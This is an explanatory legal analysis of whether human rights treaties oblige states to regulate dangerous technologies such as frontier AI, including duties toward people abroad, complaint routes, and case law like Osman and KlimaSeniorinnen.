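# State duties under human rights law to prevent technological catastrophe, and whether they cover companies' conduct abroad

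## What the question is and the law it rests on

Human rights treaties require member states to protect people's lives. The duty covers dangers from private individuals, companies and natural hazards as well as from the state's own police and soldiers. Courts worked out most of the detail in cases about threatened individuals, mudslides, rubbish tips and industrial pollution. Recently, legal scholars have asked whether the same duty covers technologies that could kill millions of people, especially advanced AI, and whether a state owes it to people in other countries.

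A company with its headquarters in state A might rent a data centre in state B and train an AI system there that could guide an amateur through making a contagious pathogen. The people most likely to die might live in state C. State A is the company's home state, meaning the state where a company is registered or has its headquarters or main management. State B is a host state, meaning another state where the company operates. State A plainly owes protection to its own residents, whom a pandemic would also reach. Whether it owes anything to the people of B and C is far less settled, and those states also have duties of their own.

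### Who owes what

Companies have no duties of their own under human rights treaties. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) is the main global treaty on rights such as life, liberty and free expression. Under its Article 2(1), "each State Party" undertakes "to respect and to ensure" those rights. The most direct legal study of AI and the right to life, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), accepts that private developers currently have no obligation under international human rights law to guard against AI as an existential threat. Companies do have a "responsibility to respect" rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), but these create no legal obligation.

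Corporate due diligence is easily confused with state due diligence. Corporate due diligence is the process by which a company identifies, prevents and accounts for its effects on human rights. State due diligence is a standard for judging whether a government took the reasonable measures open to it, whatever the outcome. A company can carry out its due diligence badly while its government meets the state standard, and the reverse is also possible.

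Lawyers divide a state's duties into three kinds. To respect a right, the state must not violate it. To protect a right, it must guard it against private actors and other dangers. To fulfil a right, it must provide the laws, services and institutions people need to enjoy it. The Covenant uses two verbs, "respect" and "ensure", and "ensure" covers both protecting and fulfilling. The UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the Covenant, applied these verbs to the right to life in *General comment No. 36* (2018). Respecting the right means refraining from conduct that kills people arbitrarily. Ensuring it includes due diligence against killings by persons or entities "whose conduct is not attributable to the State". The Committee had already said in General Comment 31 that a state fully meets its positive obligations only if it also protects people against private acts, and the International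 Commission of Jurists (2015) quoted this while the new comment was being prepared.

Privately developed technology therefore falls mainly under the duty to protect. If A's army had trained the system, or a company had done so on the army's instructions, the conduct would be A's own and the duty to respect would apply. The duty to fulfil plays a minor part, through hospitals, vaccine stocks and emergency planning.

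The classification affects how hard a claim is to prove. When soldiers kill someone arbitrarily, the killing is the breach, but when a company's product kills someone, the claimant has to show what the government should have done about the company and did not do. Governments already have a duty to supervise companies in ordinary industries. The UN Human Rights Committee expects "continuous supervision" of private organisations such as transport companies, hospitals and security firms. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights issued *General Comment No 24* because it kept seeing people harmed by states' failure to make companies comply with human rights.

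### The right to life and risks of this size

A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or ruin for millions of people or more. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Definitions of both terms vary. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, reserve "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. The US Congress set no numerical threshold. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in the risk assessment that Congress ordered in 2022, apply the term to incidents that could significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, notes that the 2022 Act mentions only human extinction as an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's wider definition, in *Existential Risk*, also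 includes the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's potential.

Human rights law has no such threshold. Each person holds the right to life separately, so a state can breach its duty towards a single villager, and a danger to three million people counts even though they are far fewer than a tenth of humanity. Scale matters later, when a court asks how much the state should have done. Bostrom's wider definition fits the law less well. Extinction would violate everyone's right to life, but a future in which humanity survives with its prospects ruined might involve no killing.

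The right to life is the main legal basis for a claim about catastrophe. Article 6(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives it to "every human being", and Article 4(2) forbids states to suspend it even in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The European Convention on Human Rights protects it in Article 2, and the American Convention and the African Charter each do so in Article 4. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, states' duty to protect life extends to all reasonably foreseeable threats, and a state can breach it even if nobody dies. This second point is especially important for a danger that could kill the claimants, judges and defendants together, because nobody would be left to bring or decide a case afterwards.

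Three other rights support it:

- **Private life.** The Covenant protects it in Article 17 and the European Convention in Article 8. It helps claimants who can show exposure to a hazard but cannot prove a threat to their lives. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), as Druzin and colleagues recount, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of this right because Romania had not seriously evaluated certain industrial risks or informed the public about them.
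- **Health.** Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers injury and disease short of death. States accept that treaty's obligations progressively, as their resources allow, which makes a breach harder to establish.
- **The benefits of science.** Article 15 of the same treaty gives everyone a right to enjoy scientific progress and its applications. A government that declines to restrict AI can invoke it too, since the technology may also save lives.

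### Three cross-border situations

An extraterritorial obligation is one a state owes to people outside its territory. Arguments about these obligations often fail to distinguish three situations that raise different legal problems. The pathogen case involves all three, depending on which state's obligations are being considered.

B's position towards the people of C is one of *activity at home that harms people abroad*. The data centre is in B's territory, so B has all the power it needs to inspect it or shut it down. But under a human rights treaty, a state owes rights only to people who stand in a particular relation to it, called jurisdiction. Whether a foreigner who has never set foot in B can stand in that relation to B is contested.

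*A company's activity abroad that harms people there* describes A's position towards the people of both B and C. The conduct and the victims are outside A's territory. A has prescriptive jurisdiction, a state's legal power to make rules for conduct, including some conduct abroad, so it could regulate its own companies wherever they operate. Whether human rights law obliges it to do so is disputed.

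C's position towards its own population is a case of *activity abroad that harms people at home*. No one doubts that C owes its residents protection, but it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in B. It can press A and B through diplomacy, restrict the system's use on its own territory and prepare its hospitals.

*The Routledge Handbook on Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations* (Gibney, Erdem Türkelli and colleagues) likewise has separate chapters on home-state regulation of corporations and on cross-border pollution. Some cases are still hard to classify. If engineers at headquarters in A direct the training run in B, part of the activity takes place in A, and the UN Human Rights Committee applies its rule on harm abroad to activities that take place "in whole or in part" within a state's territory.

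Catastrophic risk blurs it further, because a danger large enough to kill people everywhere also threatens people in the home state. A resident of A could argue that A must act on the training run in B to protect its own population. That claim would not depend on A owing anything to foreigners, but it would still have to show that A could reasonably have done something about conduct in another country.

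### How much weight each source carries

An assertion that states "must" regulate AI may rest on a treaty article or on a professor's reading of one. In descending order of weight:

1. **Treaty text** binds every state that has ratified the treaty, subject to any valid reservations.
2. **A binding judgment**, such as one from the European Court of Human Rights, binds the state that lost the case. Other states under the same convention can expect the court to follow it.
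3. **An advisory opinion** is a court's answer to a legal question outside a dispute. It is authoritative, but it is not a binding judgment against any state. The International Court of Justice gave one on climate change on 23 July 2025.
4. **A general comment** is a UN treaty committee's published interpretation of its treaty, influential but not binding. The committees' findings on individual complaints, which they call "views", have similar standing. Regional bodies publish general comments too: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights hoped that its own, on the right to life, would be "a useful guide".
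5. **A UN report** or official statement can supply facts and recommendations. When the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned of an "existential risk" from advanced AI, as reported by Katanich (2026), in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, he created no obligation for anyone.
6. **Scholarship** argues a position. It matters as far as it persuades judges and governments.

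Under Article 2(1) of the Covenant, a state owes the rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". In paragraph 63 of its general comment, the UN Human Rights Committee interprets these words as covering two groups, people within the territory and people subject to the state's jurisdiction. It includes in the second group some people far away whose lives the state's activities affect directly and foreseeably. A government can answer that the drafters wrote "and", so a person must meet both conditions. The US State Department's *Memorandum Opinion on the Geographic Scope of the International Covenant* (2010) starts from Article 2(1) as the governing provision. A state does not break the treaty merely by rejecting the Committee's interpretation, so anyone who relies on paragraph 63 has to defend it as the better reading of the text.

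Druzin and colleagues base their case for a duty to regulate AI on the precautionary principle, under which lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. They read General comment No. 36 as explicitly endorsing this principle, but the Committee wrote only that states should "pay due regard to the precautionary approach", in a paragraph about the environment. For harm across borders, they rely on a 2017 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that states can be responsible for significant damage to people outside their territory. They say the court's principle "clearly" applies to AI. It may well apply, but the court was answering a question about the environment, and the scholars themselves extended the principle to AI.

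Little other scholarship exists to test them against. Voeneky (2018) observed in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* that debates on governing such risks had left out human rights. Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, still found no in-depth research on how AI and the right to life interact. Yuval Shany, lead author of General comment No. 36, has since addressed the wider question of whether existing human rights law can govern AI companies, in a white paper that lists seven principles for doing so.

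### The older rule between states

Long before the human rights treaties, states had a duty to one another not to let their territory be a source of serious harm to their neighbours. The classic authority is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

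This rule against cross-border harm resembles the duty to protect, since both require a government to exercise due diligence over private conduct, but they differ in who holds the right. Under the older rule, B owes the duty to C as a state. C's government can bring a claim without proving that its citizens fall within B's jurisdiction, but it can also decide not to, for reasons of trade or alliance. A bereaved family in C has no claim of its own under this rule, whereas under a human rights treaty the family holds the right, provided that the treaty covers them.

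Druzin and colleagues are drawn to human rights law partly because it already has bodies that can monitor states and hear complaints, whereas a tribunal with jurisdiction over a purely interstate claim about AI might be hard to find. The two areas of law also influence each other. The UN Human Rights Committee says that a state's obligations under international environmental law should inform the content of the right to life, and vice versa. A court may therefore use the older rule to interpret a human rights treaty, but a breach of one is not automatically a breach of the other.

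### The questions in order

A claim that a state has failed in its duty to protect people from a dangerous technology depends on the following questions. Courts often consider jurisdiction early because it can determine whether they may hear the case. It comes later here because a claim by the state's own residents about activity at home depends only on the first four questions.

1. Does a treaty that protects the right to life bind the state, and can anyone bring a complaint under it?
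2. Was there enough evidence of danger to set off the duty?
3. Did the state take the reasonable measures open to it?
4. Do the cost of further measures or the rights of other people justify its having stopped where it did?
5. If the people at risk live abroad, are they within the state's jurisdiction?
6. If the company acts abroad, does the duty require its home state to control what it does there?

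## Which treaties bind the states where developers are based, and who can complain

Most companies that train frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models) are headquartered in the United States or China. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) binds the United States, but individuals cannot bring complaints against it under that treaty. China signed the ICCPR in 1998 but has never ratified it. Britain, France and Canada have smaller AI industries and have accepted more outside scrutiny. The United Arab Emirates, where companies are building very large AI data centres, has accepted little such scrutiny.

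A state takes on a treaty's obligations when it ratifies or accedes to it, and signature alone has only slight effects. The table below shows the status of the six states in July 2026 under the ICCPR and its companion treaty, the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (ICESCR), according to the Dutch government's treaty database. It also covers regional treaties and complaint procedures.

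| State | ICCPR | ICESCR | Regional convention | Can individuals complain to an international body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Party, 1992 | Signed 1977, not ratified | None in force (signed the American Convention, never ratified it) | Not under the ICCPR; only to the Inter-American Commission, which makes recommendations |
| China | Signed 1998, not ratified | Party, 2001 | None | No |
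| United Kingdom | Party, 1976 | Party, 1976 | European Convention | Yes, to the European Court of Human Rights; not under the ICCPR |
| France | Party, 1980 | Party, 1980 | European Convention | Yes, to the European Court or under the ICCPR |
| Canada | Party, 1976 | Party, 1976 | None | Yes, under the ICCPR; also to the Inter-American Commission |
| United Arab Emirates | Not a party | Not a party | Arab Charter on Human Rights | No |

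Individuals can bring complaints against a state under the ICCPR to the UN Human Rights Committee only if the state has also joined the *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, a separate treaty with 116 parties in 2025. Canada joined in 1976, the year it joined both covenants, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *International Human Rights Treaties to which Canada is a Party*. France joined in 1984 with a reservation that bars the Committee from taking up a matter that another international body is examining or has already considered. Someone who first takes a case against France to the European Court therefore usually can't take it to the Committee afterwards.

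### The United States, China and the Emirates

One of the five reservations the United States attached to the ICCPR concerns Article 6, on the right to life. It preserves the death penalty, including for crimes that people committed before they turned 18, and eleven European governments objected to it in 1993. The reservation does not affect the duty under Article 6 to protect people from dangerous private activities, so that duty binds the United States in full.

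The ICCPR is hard to enforce against the United States. The United States declared that Articles 1 to 27 are "not self-executing", so in practice American courts will not apply them without legislation from Congress. It also stated that the federal government would implement the treaty only as far as its own powers extend, and would leave the rest to state and local governments. But Article 50 applies the treaty to every part of a federal state, so the federal government could not excuse a failure to regulate AI by saying that it was California's responsibility. People outside American territory face a further obstacle, because the United States has repeatedly told the Committee that it does not owe them ICCPR rights.

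China has signed but not ratified the ICCPR, so the general law of treaties obliges it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it decides whether to ratify. It would be hard to derive a duty to supervise AI companies from that obligation. The ICCPR does apply in Hong Kong and Macao, so a laboratory in Hong Kong is on territory where the treaty protects the right to life, unlike one across the border in Shenzhen.

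Other treaties fill part of the gap. Article 12 of the ICESCR, which has bound China since 2001, requires states to take steps for "the prevention, treatment and control of epidemic" disease. That fits the case of an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen, although a claimant would have to argue from the right to health. Article 6 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which binds China and the Emirates, recognizes every child's inherent right to life. China made a reservation to that article to protect its family planning policy, and the United States has never ratified the convention. A general catastrophe would also threaten children, so a duty to protect their lives would in practice require much the same measures as a duty to protect everyone's.

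The Emirates have joined neither covenant. MENA Rights Group's *Continued restrictions on civil and political rights* reports that the Emirates "noted" most of other governments' recommendations to ratify human rights treaties, which in diplomatic usage means they did not accept them. The Emirates have ratified the Arab Charter, which protects life in Article 5 but gives individuals no complaint procedure.

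### Whether the right to life binds as custom

Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law. It binds states even if they have not ratified a treaty, so a customary right to life would bind China and the United Arab Emirates. The evidence for such a right is good. Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to life, and the great majority of states have since accepted treaties that protect it. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights regards the ban on arbitrary killing as both custom and a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart.

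This evidence is strongest for killings by the state. A claim about privately developed AI must rely on the duty to protect, for which the evidence of custom is thinner. Governments everywhere regulate dangerous industries, but this practice establishes custom only if they believe international law requires it, and they may simply want to prevent accidents. The American Law Institute's influential 1987 restatement of US foreign relations law lists murder as a breach of customary human rights law when a state practises, encourages or condones it as a matter of policy. Regulating a risky company badly would not, by itself, meet that description.

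Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, which would bind states regardless of treaties, and that it requires states to act on AI under the right to life. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal contours. Even if they are right about its status, the principle only concerns how a state should treat uncertain dangers, so the duty to protect people must come from another rule. For China, that rule would have to be found in custom or the narrower treaties.

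No UN committee hears claims that a state has violated the customary right to life, and the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The older rule against cross-border harm is more firmly established in custom than the right to life, and the court relied on it in its 2025 opinion on climate change. That rule binds China and the United Arab Emirates too, but states owe this duty only to each other.

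### The available routes

Anyone subject to Canada's or France's jurisdiction who claims to be a victim can complain to the UN Human Rights Committee after trying the national courts. The Committee can find a violation and recommend compensation or a change in the law, but it cannot compel a government to comply. It has already received complaints about large-scale dangers. It declared those about radioactive waste in Canada and French nuclear tests in the Pacific inadmissible. In 2022 it found that Australia had violated Torres Strait Islanders' rights to private life and culture by failing to protect them adequately against climate change, but it did not find a violation of the right to life.

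*Another state* can complain under Article 41 of the ICCPR if both governments have accepted that procedure. The United States accepted it on ratification. Britain did too, but only for complaints by states that had themselves accepted it at least twelve months earlier. The complaining state does not have to show that it or its citizens have suffered anything, which is a considerable advantage when the danger is to everyone. However, the Committee does not rule on whether the state broke the treaty. It tries to broker a friendly settlement, and if that fails, its report may contain only a brief statement of the facts together with the two governments' submissions. Article 41 took effect on 28 March 1979, but no government is known to have brought a complaint under it, and few would want to bring the first one against the United States.

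The European Court of Human Rights, a regional court, has much more power. It hears complaints against Britain and France, where developers include Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris. Individuals, groups and non-governmental organisations that claim to be victims can complain, as can other member states. The court can award compensation and, in urgent cases, order temporary measures, and a committee of government representatives supervises compliance with its judgments. It has used these powers in cases about industrial hazards and, since 2024, climate change. No comparable court covers the other four states. Americans and Canadians can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights under a declaration of 1948, but it can only make recommendations to their governments. In 2005 a group of Inuit asked it to hold the United States responsible for the effects of global warming,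 but it declined to process the petition the following year.

National courts differ widely in who can sue and what judges can do. In one of the strongest rulings, the Dutch Supreme Court in 2019 upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least a quarter from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Dutch law allowed the claimant, a foundation called Urgenda, to sue on behalf of residents, and the court relied partly on the right to life in the European Convention. In Britain, the Human Rights Act lets only victims sue under the Convention, and judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention but cannot strike it down. An American claimant would have to rely on the US Constitution or on legislation, because the ICCPR is not self-executing.

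The UN General Assembly can request an *advisory opinion* from the International Court of Justice by majority vote. No state can veto the request, and the states most concerned need not consent. Individuals cannot request one. Vanuatu and its allies used this procedure for climate change, as the Assembly had earlier for nuclear weapons. Advisory opinions are not binding, but the Assembly could request one about AI without identifying a victim, even if some states had not ratified the relevant treaties. The court's answer would depend heavily on how diplomats worded the question.

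*Periodic review* covers the most states and has the least force. Parties to the ICCPR report to the UN Human Rights Committee, which also hears from campaigners and publishes criticism and recommendations. In its 2014 review of the United States, the committee recommended that the country reconsider its reservations and declarations with a view to withdrawing them, but the United States has kept them. In the separate Universal Periodic Review, governments examine one another's records, including those of states outside the covenants. The United Arab Emirates' *National report* (2023), for example, went to a session in May of that year. A government can decline to take part, as the United States did for its own session in November 2025. Periodic review can cover global dangers. In 2017 the UN committee on discrimination against women recommended that Norway review its oil and gas policy because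 of climate change.

### Victim status

Most complaint procedures open to individuals require the claimant to be a victim. The European Court and the UN Human Rights Committee both reject an *actio popularis*, a complaint brought in the public interest by someone who is not personally affected. A person can sometimes complain before any harm occurs, but the European Court then requires reasonable and convincing evidence, not just suspicion or conjecture, that a violation will probably affect that person.

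This rule works well for a family living below an unstable rubbish tip, but badly for a danger that threatens everyone to a similar degree. If everyone counts as a victim, the rule no longer limits who can complain, and if nobody does, a state could neglect the gravest dangers without facing a claim. The European Court of Human Rights addressed this problem in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024).

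### KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland

The applicants were a Swiss association of older women concerned about global warming and four of its members, born between 1931 and 1942. Greenpeace's *Victory for Swiss Senior Women for Climate Protection* put the membership at more than 2,500 women aged 64 and over. Heatwaves kill older women at higher rates than most other people. In 2016 the applicants asked the Swiss authorities to do more to cut emissions, and the authorities refused. Swiss courts then rejected their case. The Federal Supreme Court did so in 2020, partly because it considered that the women's rights were not yet affected with sufficient intensity. The applicants then took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, relying on the rights to life, private life and access to a court.

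The court set two requirements for individual applicants in paragraph 487 of its judgment. Applicants must face a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change, so that the government's action or inaction has significant consequences for them. They must also have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate. The court called this threshold "especially high", and all four women failed to reach it. The court accepted that heatwaves had affected their quality of life, but none had shown that she had a critical medical condition that public adaptation measures or her own reasonable precautions could not relieve.

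The association faced a different test, set out in paragraph 502. It had to be lawfully established in the country or entitled to act there. Its statutes had to dedicate it to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, which could include protecting them against climate change. It also had to be genuinely qualified and representative to act for people in the country who faced specific threats to their lives, health or well-being. The association met these conditions. It did not have to show that any member would have qualified as a victim alone, which is why it could succeed where the four women had failed. The court explained that associations may be the only practical way for people to defend their interests in so complex a field, and that future generations, who will bear much of the burden, cannot take part in today's decisions.

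Switzerland also argued that its emissions were too small a share of the world's to make a difference. The court found it enough that reasonable measures the authorities had not taken could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or reducing the harm. It did not require proof that the harm would have been avoided "but for" Switzerland's failures. A court could give the same answer to a government that argued that regulating its own AI developers was pointless because developers elsewhere would carry on. The measures would still need a real prospect of reducing the danger, which may be harder to show for AI than for emissions, where every tonne avoided helps a little.

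The European Court of Human Rights found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life in Article 8, and unanimously that it had violated the right of access to a court in Article 6(1), according to the court's *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). Switzerland had left critical gaps in its climate laws. It had not set a limit on its remaining national emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and it had missed its earlier reduction targets. The Swiss courts had failed to examine the association's complaint seriously.

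The court examined the association's complaint under Article 8 alone, so it did not find a violation of the right to life under Article 2. It noted that the principles under the two articles are largely similar, and anyone who cites the case for a duty to prevent deaths from AI is relying on that similarity.

Judge Tim Eicke, the only dissenter on Article 8, thought the majority had gone beyond what the court may legitimately do and had encouraged false hopes that litigation could solve the problem. The judgment left the choice of measures to Switzerland and awarded the association only its costs. Events since have given Eicke some support. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared in June 2024 that the country had already done enough, and International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* still listed the case's status as "in progress" in April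 2026.

### When everyone is at risk

Suppose a woman in London fears that an AI system will help someone start a pandemic. Her strongest argument would be that she needs individual protection. She may have no reasonable way to protect herself from an engineered virus with no vaccine, whereas elderly people can keep cool during a heatwave.

Exposure would be harder to prove. A judge could ask only how grave the danger to the applicant is, and a sufficiently likely catastrophe would then make victims of the whole population. Or the judge could compare her with other people. This seems more likely, because the European Court tries to keep out public-interest complaints and considers an applicant's particular vulnerabilities and local conditions. She might then succeed if she had a severe immune disorder or worked on an infectious diseases ward. The individual test is therefore hardest to meet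 for the largest risk, human extinction, because everyone would die and no applicant could show that she was more exposed than others.

An association looks more promising, but the European Court justified its looser test for associations by the special features of climate change. In January 2025, in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, a case about the illegal dumping of toxic waste near Naples, it refused to extend that test to the associations that had joined the complaint. The court has not decided whether the test covers AI, so lawyers for an association would have to show that AI resembles climate change more than toxic waste. They could argue that the danger is global and possibly irreversible, that its causes are too complex for most individuals to litigate, and that people not yet born have a stake in it. A government could reply that climate change is already killing people, and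 that a large scientific consensus and a series of treaties support the duty to act on it, while neither exists for AI catastrophe.

A narrower complaint, like the one that succeeded in *Tătar v. Romania*, might be easier to bring. Someone plausibly endangered by a specific AI facility or experiment could complain that the government never assessed its risks. She would still need a personal connection to the hazard but would not have to prove that a catastrophe was going to happen.

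### Proposals to litigate, and the objections

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many contributors work on catastrophic risks, have debated whether activists should try any of this. Ramiro (2022, *Would it make sense to use human rights law against catastrophic risks*) asked whether the approach then emerging in climate cases could also work against the spread of weapons of mass destruction or risky research such as gain-of-function experiments, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Ramiro accepted that UN resolutions on rights and the climate had no "teeth" of their own, but argued that they give lawyers and politicians arguments. Ramiro gave the example of Brazil, whose Supreme Court had ruled that the Paris Agreement on climate change has the status of a human rights treaty and so ranks above ordinary legislation.

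The simplest version of the proposal for AI targets the United States. Article 6 of the ICCPR binds it, its officials have heard the warnings, and it has the power to license and supervise developers. But individuals cannot file complaints against it, so another government would have to act under Article 41 and risk American displeasure for a report that could not find a violation. The practical benefit would be publicity, and perhaps an argument that American politicians who already want regulation could use.

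A more ambitious proposal, on the German legal site Verfassungsblog, would make negative human rights (the rights not to be harmed or interfered with) legally binding to guard against AI harms that nobody can foresee in detail. Its proponents acknowledge that this goes beyond how human rights law understands those rights today, so it is a proposal for new law. *The Vanuatu Initiative*, a forum post adapted from an article its author wrote with Gabriel Wedy and Luciane Moessa, also promotes the idea of rights for future generations, arguing that much existing policy already rests on rights.

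On the forum, Tom Henry feared that treating every problem as a human rights issue would dilute the concept and make it harder to focus on the most important ones. Ramiro partly agreed, but asked why a real risk of nuclear catastrophe should count for less than a failure to deter torture, and wondered whether the difference was one of probability. A court would ask a similar question, since human rights law already covers some risks of death and excludes others that are too remote.

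A commenter called Sabs was more worried about abuse, and illustrated this with an imaginary news report from 2029. In it, a residents' group persuades a British judge that planners have not considered the existential risks of making advanced chips, and delays a new factory by at least five years. Sabs argued that environmental review and consultation rights had already made infrastructure far more expensive, and cited a Brookings study of American highways. Ramiro replied that the study attributed about half of the increase in spending per mile to rising incomes, though it also found evidence that "citizen voice" had grown more influential. Ramiro doubted that courts were powerful or daring enough to halt a whole technology. A judge might act against something with an understandable path to harm, such as gain-of-function research, but probably not against technological development in general.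 Ramiro still considered abuse a real problem with the idea.

The objections that courts are too weak and that they could do too much damage apply to different institutions. The UN Human Rights Committee could not delay a chip factory, but a national planning court could, and Sabs's example depends on such a court. The European Court falls in between because it can bind a government, but in *KlimaSeniorinnen* it ruled the individual applicants' complaints inadmissible and left the remedy to the state. A legislature worried about obstruction could also limit who may sue, set short deadlines, or let judges order a proper risk assessment without letting them stop construction.

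Ramiro also noted that regulation achieves little if companies can move to places where it does not apply. Most frontier developers are already outside the European Court's reach. A judgment against Britain or France would bind a government with some influence over the industry, but the United States and China, which have far more, would not be parties to the case and could carry on as before.

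## How much evidence of danger sets off the duty

Even with a treaty that binds the government and a body that will hear her complaint, a claimant must show that there was enough evidence of danger to require the government to act. Courts and treaty bodies have set very different thresholds. The hardest to meet comes from a case about police protection, and one of the easiest from an opinion on deep-sea mining.

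### A real and immediate risk

In 1986 the headmaster of a London school noticed that a teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, had become attached to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. Paget-Lewis followed one of Ahmet's friends home, and in April 1987 he changed his name to Paul Ahmet Yildirim Osman. The school told the police it was worried. Over the following months someone threw a brick through the Osmans' window, smashed their car windscreen and jammed their front door lock with superglue. In December Paget-Lewis's car collided with a van carrying Ahmet's friend, and the van's driver recalled him saying that in a few months he would be "doing life". The police went to arrest him for criminal damage, but he was not at home, and they did little more to trace him than put his name on a national computer. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet. The same night he wounded the school's deputy head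 and killed the deputy head's son.

The test for whether a state has breached its duty to protect the right to life comes from paragraph 116 of the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A state breaches this duty if its authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people from someone else's crimes, and failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have averted it.

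The words "ought to have known" mean that a government cannot escape responsibility by failing to look for danger. The court also rejected Britain's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard could breach the duty. But it did not want to place an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the police, who have limited resources, cannot predict how people will behave and must respect the rights of suspects.

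The family lost on the right to life but won on a separate complaint that British judges had wrongly blocked their negligence claim against the police. The court found no "decisive stage" at which the police should have realised that the Osmans' lives were at real and immediate risk. None of the vandalism threatened life, and no evidence linked Paget-Lewis to it. A psychiatrist had examined him three times without finding him mentally ill. The court assessed the police on what they could have known at the time, so a catastrophe would not by itself prove that a government had breached its duty.

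It would be hard to show that a risk from frontier AI is "immediate" or that its victims are "identified", because nobody can say when an engineered pandemic would begin or who would die in it. The court has since relaxed the need to identify victims. In *Tagayeva v. Russia* (2017), on the Beslan school siege, it found a breach because the authorities had fairly specific warning of an attack on a school in the area, although they could not have named the victims. A tip-off that a particular group was using an AI model to prepare an attack might therefore be enough, but a general warning about the technology would not.

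*Osman*, however, concerned operational measures, the emergency steps that police take against a particular threat. The court separately requires states to regulate dangerous activities, and Druzin and colleagues cite its rulings on a waste site and a reservoir as evidence of a more precautionary approach. This regulatory duty suits AI better, since the complaint would be that the state lacked adequate laws, not that police failed to act. But engineers already understood that rubbish tips can explode and reservoirs can flood, so those cases do not settle how much evidence a claimant needs when experts disagree about whether the hazard exists.

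### Reasonably foreseeable threats

In *General comment No. 36*, the UN Human Rights Committee extended the duty to all "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life. It cited the key paragraph of *Osman* in support of the state's duty of due diligence but left out the requirements that the risk be immediate and the victims identified. It kept the court's concern about burdens, so a state has to take only measures that do not burden it disproportionately.

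The Committee says states should, when necessary, plan for disasters such as radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks" that disrupt essential services. This implies that a threat can be foreseeable even if nobody can predict when it will occur or whom it will harm.

The Committee's position that a state can breach the right to life even when nobody dies has a narrower basis than it may seem. The first decision it cites is *Chongwe v. Zambia*, in which police shot and wounded an opposition politician. Surviving a shooting is quite different from being exposed to a technology that may never harm anyone. The Committee also does not define "reasonably foreseeable", and it has been stricter in deciding individual complaints than the general comment suggests.

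### Why the climate claims failed

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2020) concern Ioane Teitiota, who moved from Kiribati to New Zealand in 2007. Kiribati is a Pacific state whose islands rise no more than three metres above the sea. Teitiota asked for protection because salt water was ruining the wells and crops on Tarawa, where he had lived, and people had died in fights over the shrinking land. A New Zealand tribunal found him entirely credible, but held that the risk to his life remained "firmly in the realm of conjecture or surmise". New Zealand deported him in September 2015.

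In deportation cases the Committee requires a real and personal risk of irreparable harm. General conditions in a country suffice only in the most extreme cases. The Committee also defers to the national authorities unless their assessment was clearly arbitrary, manifestly wrong or a denial of justice. Teitiota could not meet this standard because he had never been involved in a land dispute, had described growing crops as difficult rather than impossible, and faced much the same dangers as everyone else in Kiribati. Two members dissented, one of whom, Duncan Laki Muhumuza, thought conditions there grave enough to pose a real, personal and foreseeable risk, according to The Ecologist's *Climate refugee ruling sets 'global precedent'*. The majority accepted that worsening climate change could one day make such deportations unlawful.

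This demanding standard makes some sense for deportation. New Zealand did not control conditions on Tarawa, and the Committee only had to decide whether New Zealand could send one man back there. The standard makes less sense when a woman complains about a danger that her own government could reduce. Requiring her to show that she was in more danger than her neighbours would recreate the problem that individual applicants face after *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

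The Committee might not even consider whether the state broke the treaty in her case. Outside deportation cases, it first expects a complainant to show an existing or imminent threat, a rule that has defeated complaints about nuclear weapons. So although the Committee left immediacy out of its general comment, a complainant still has to show it to be heard.

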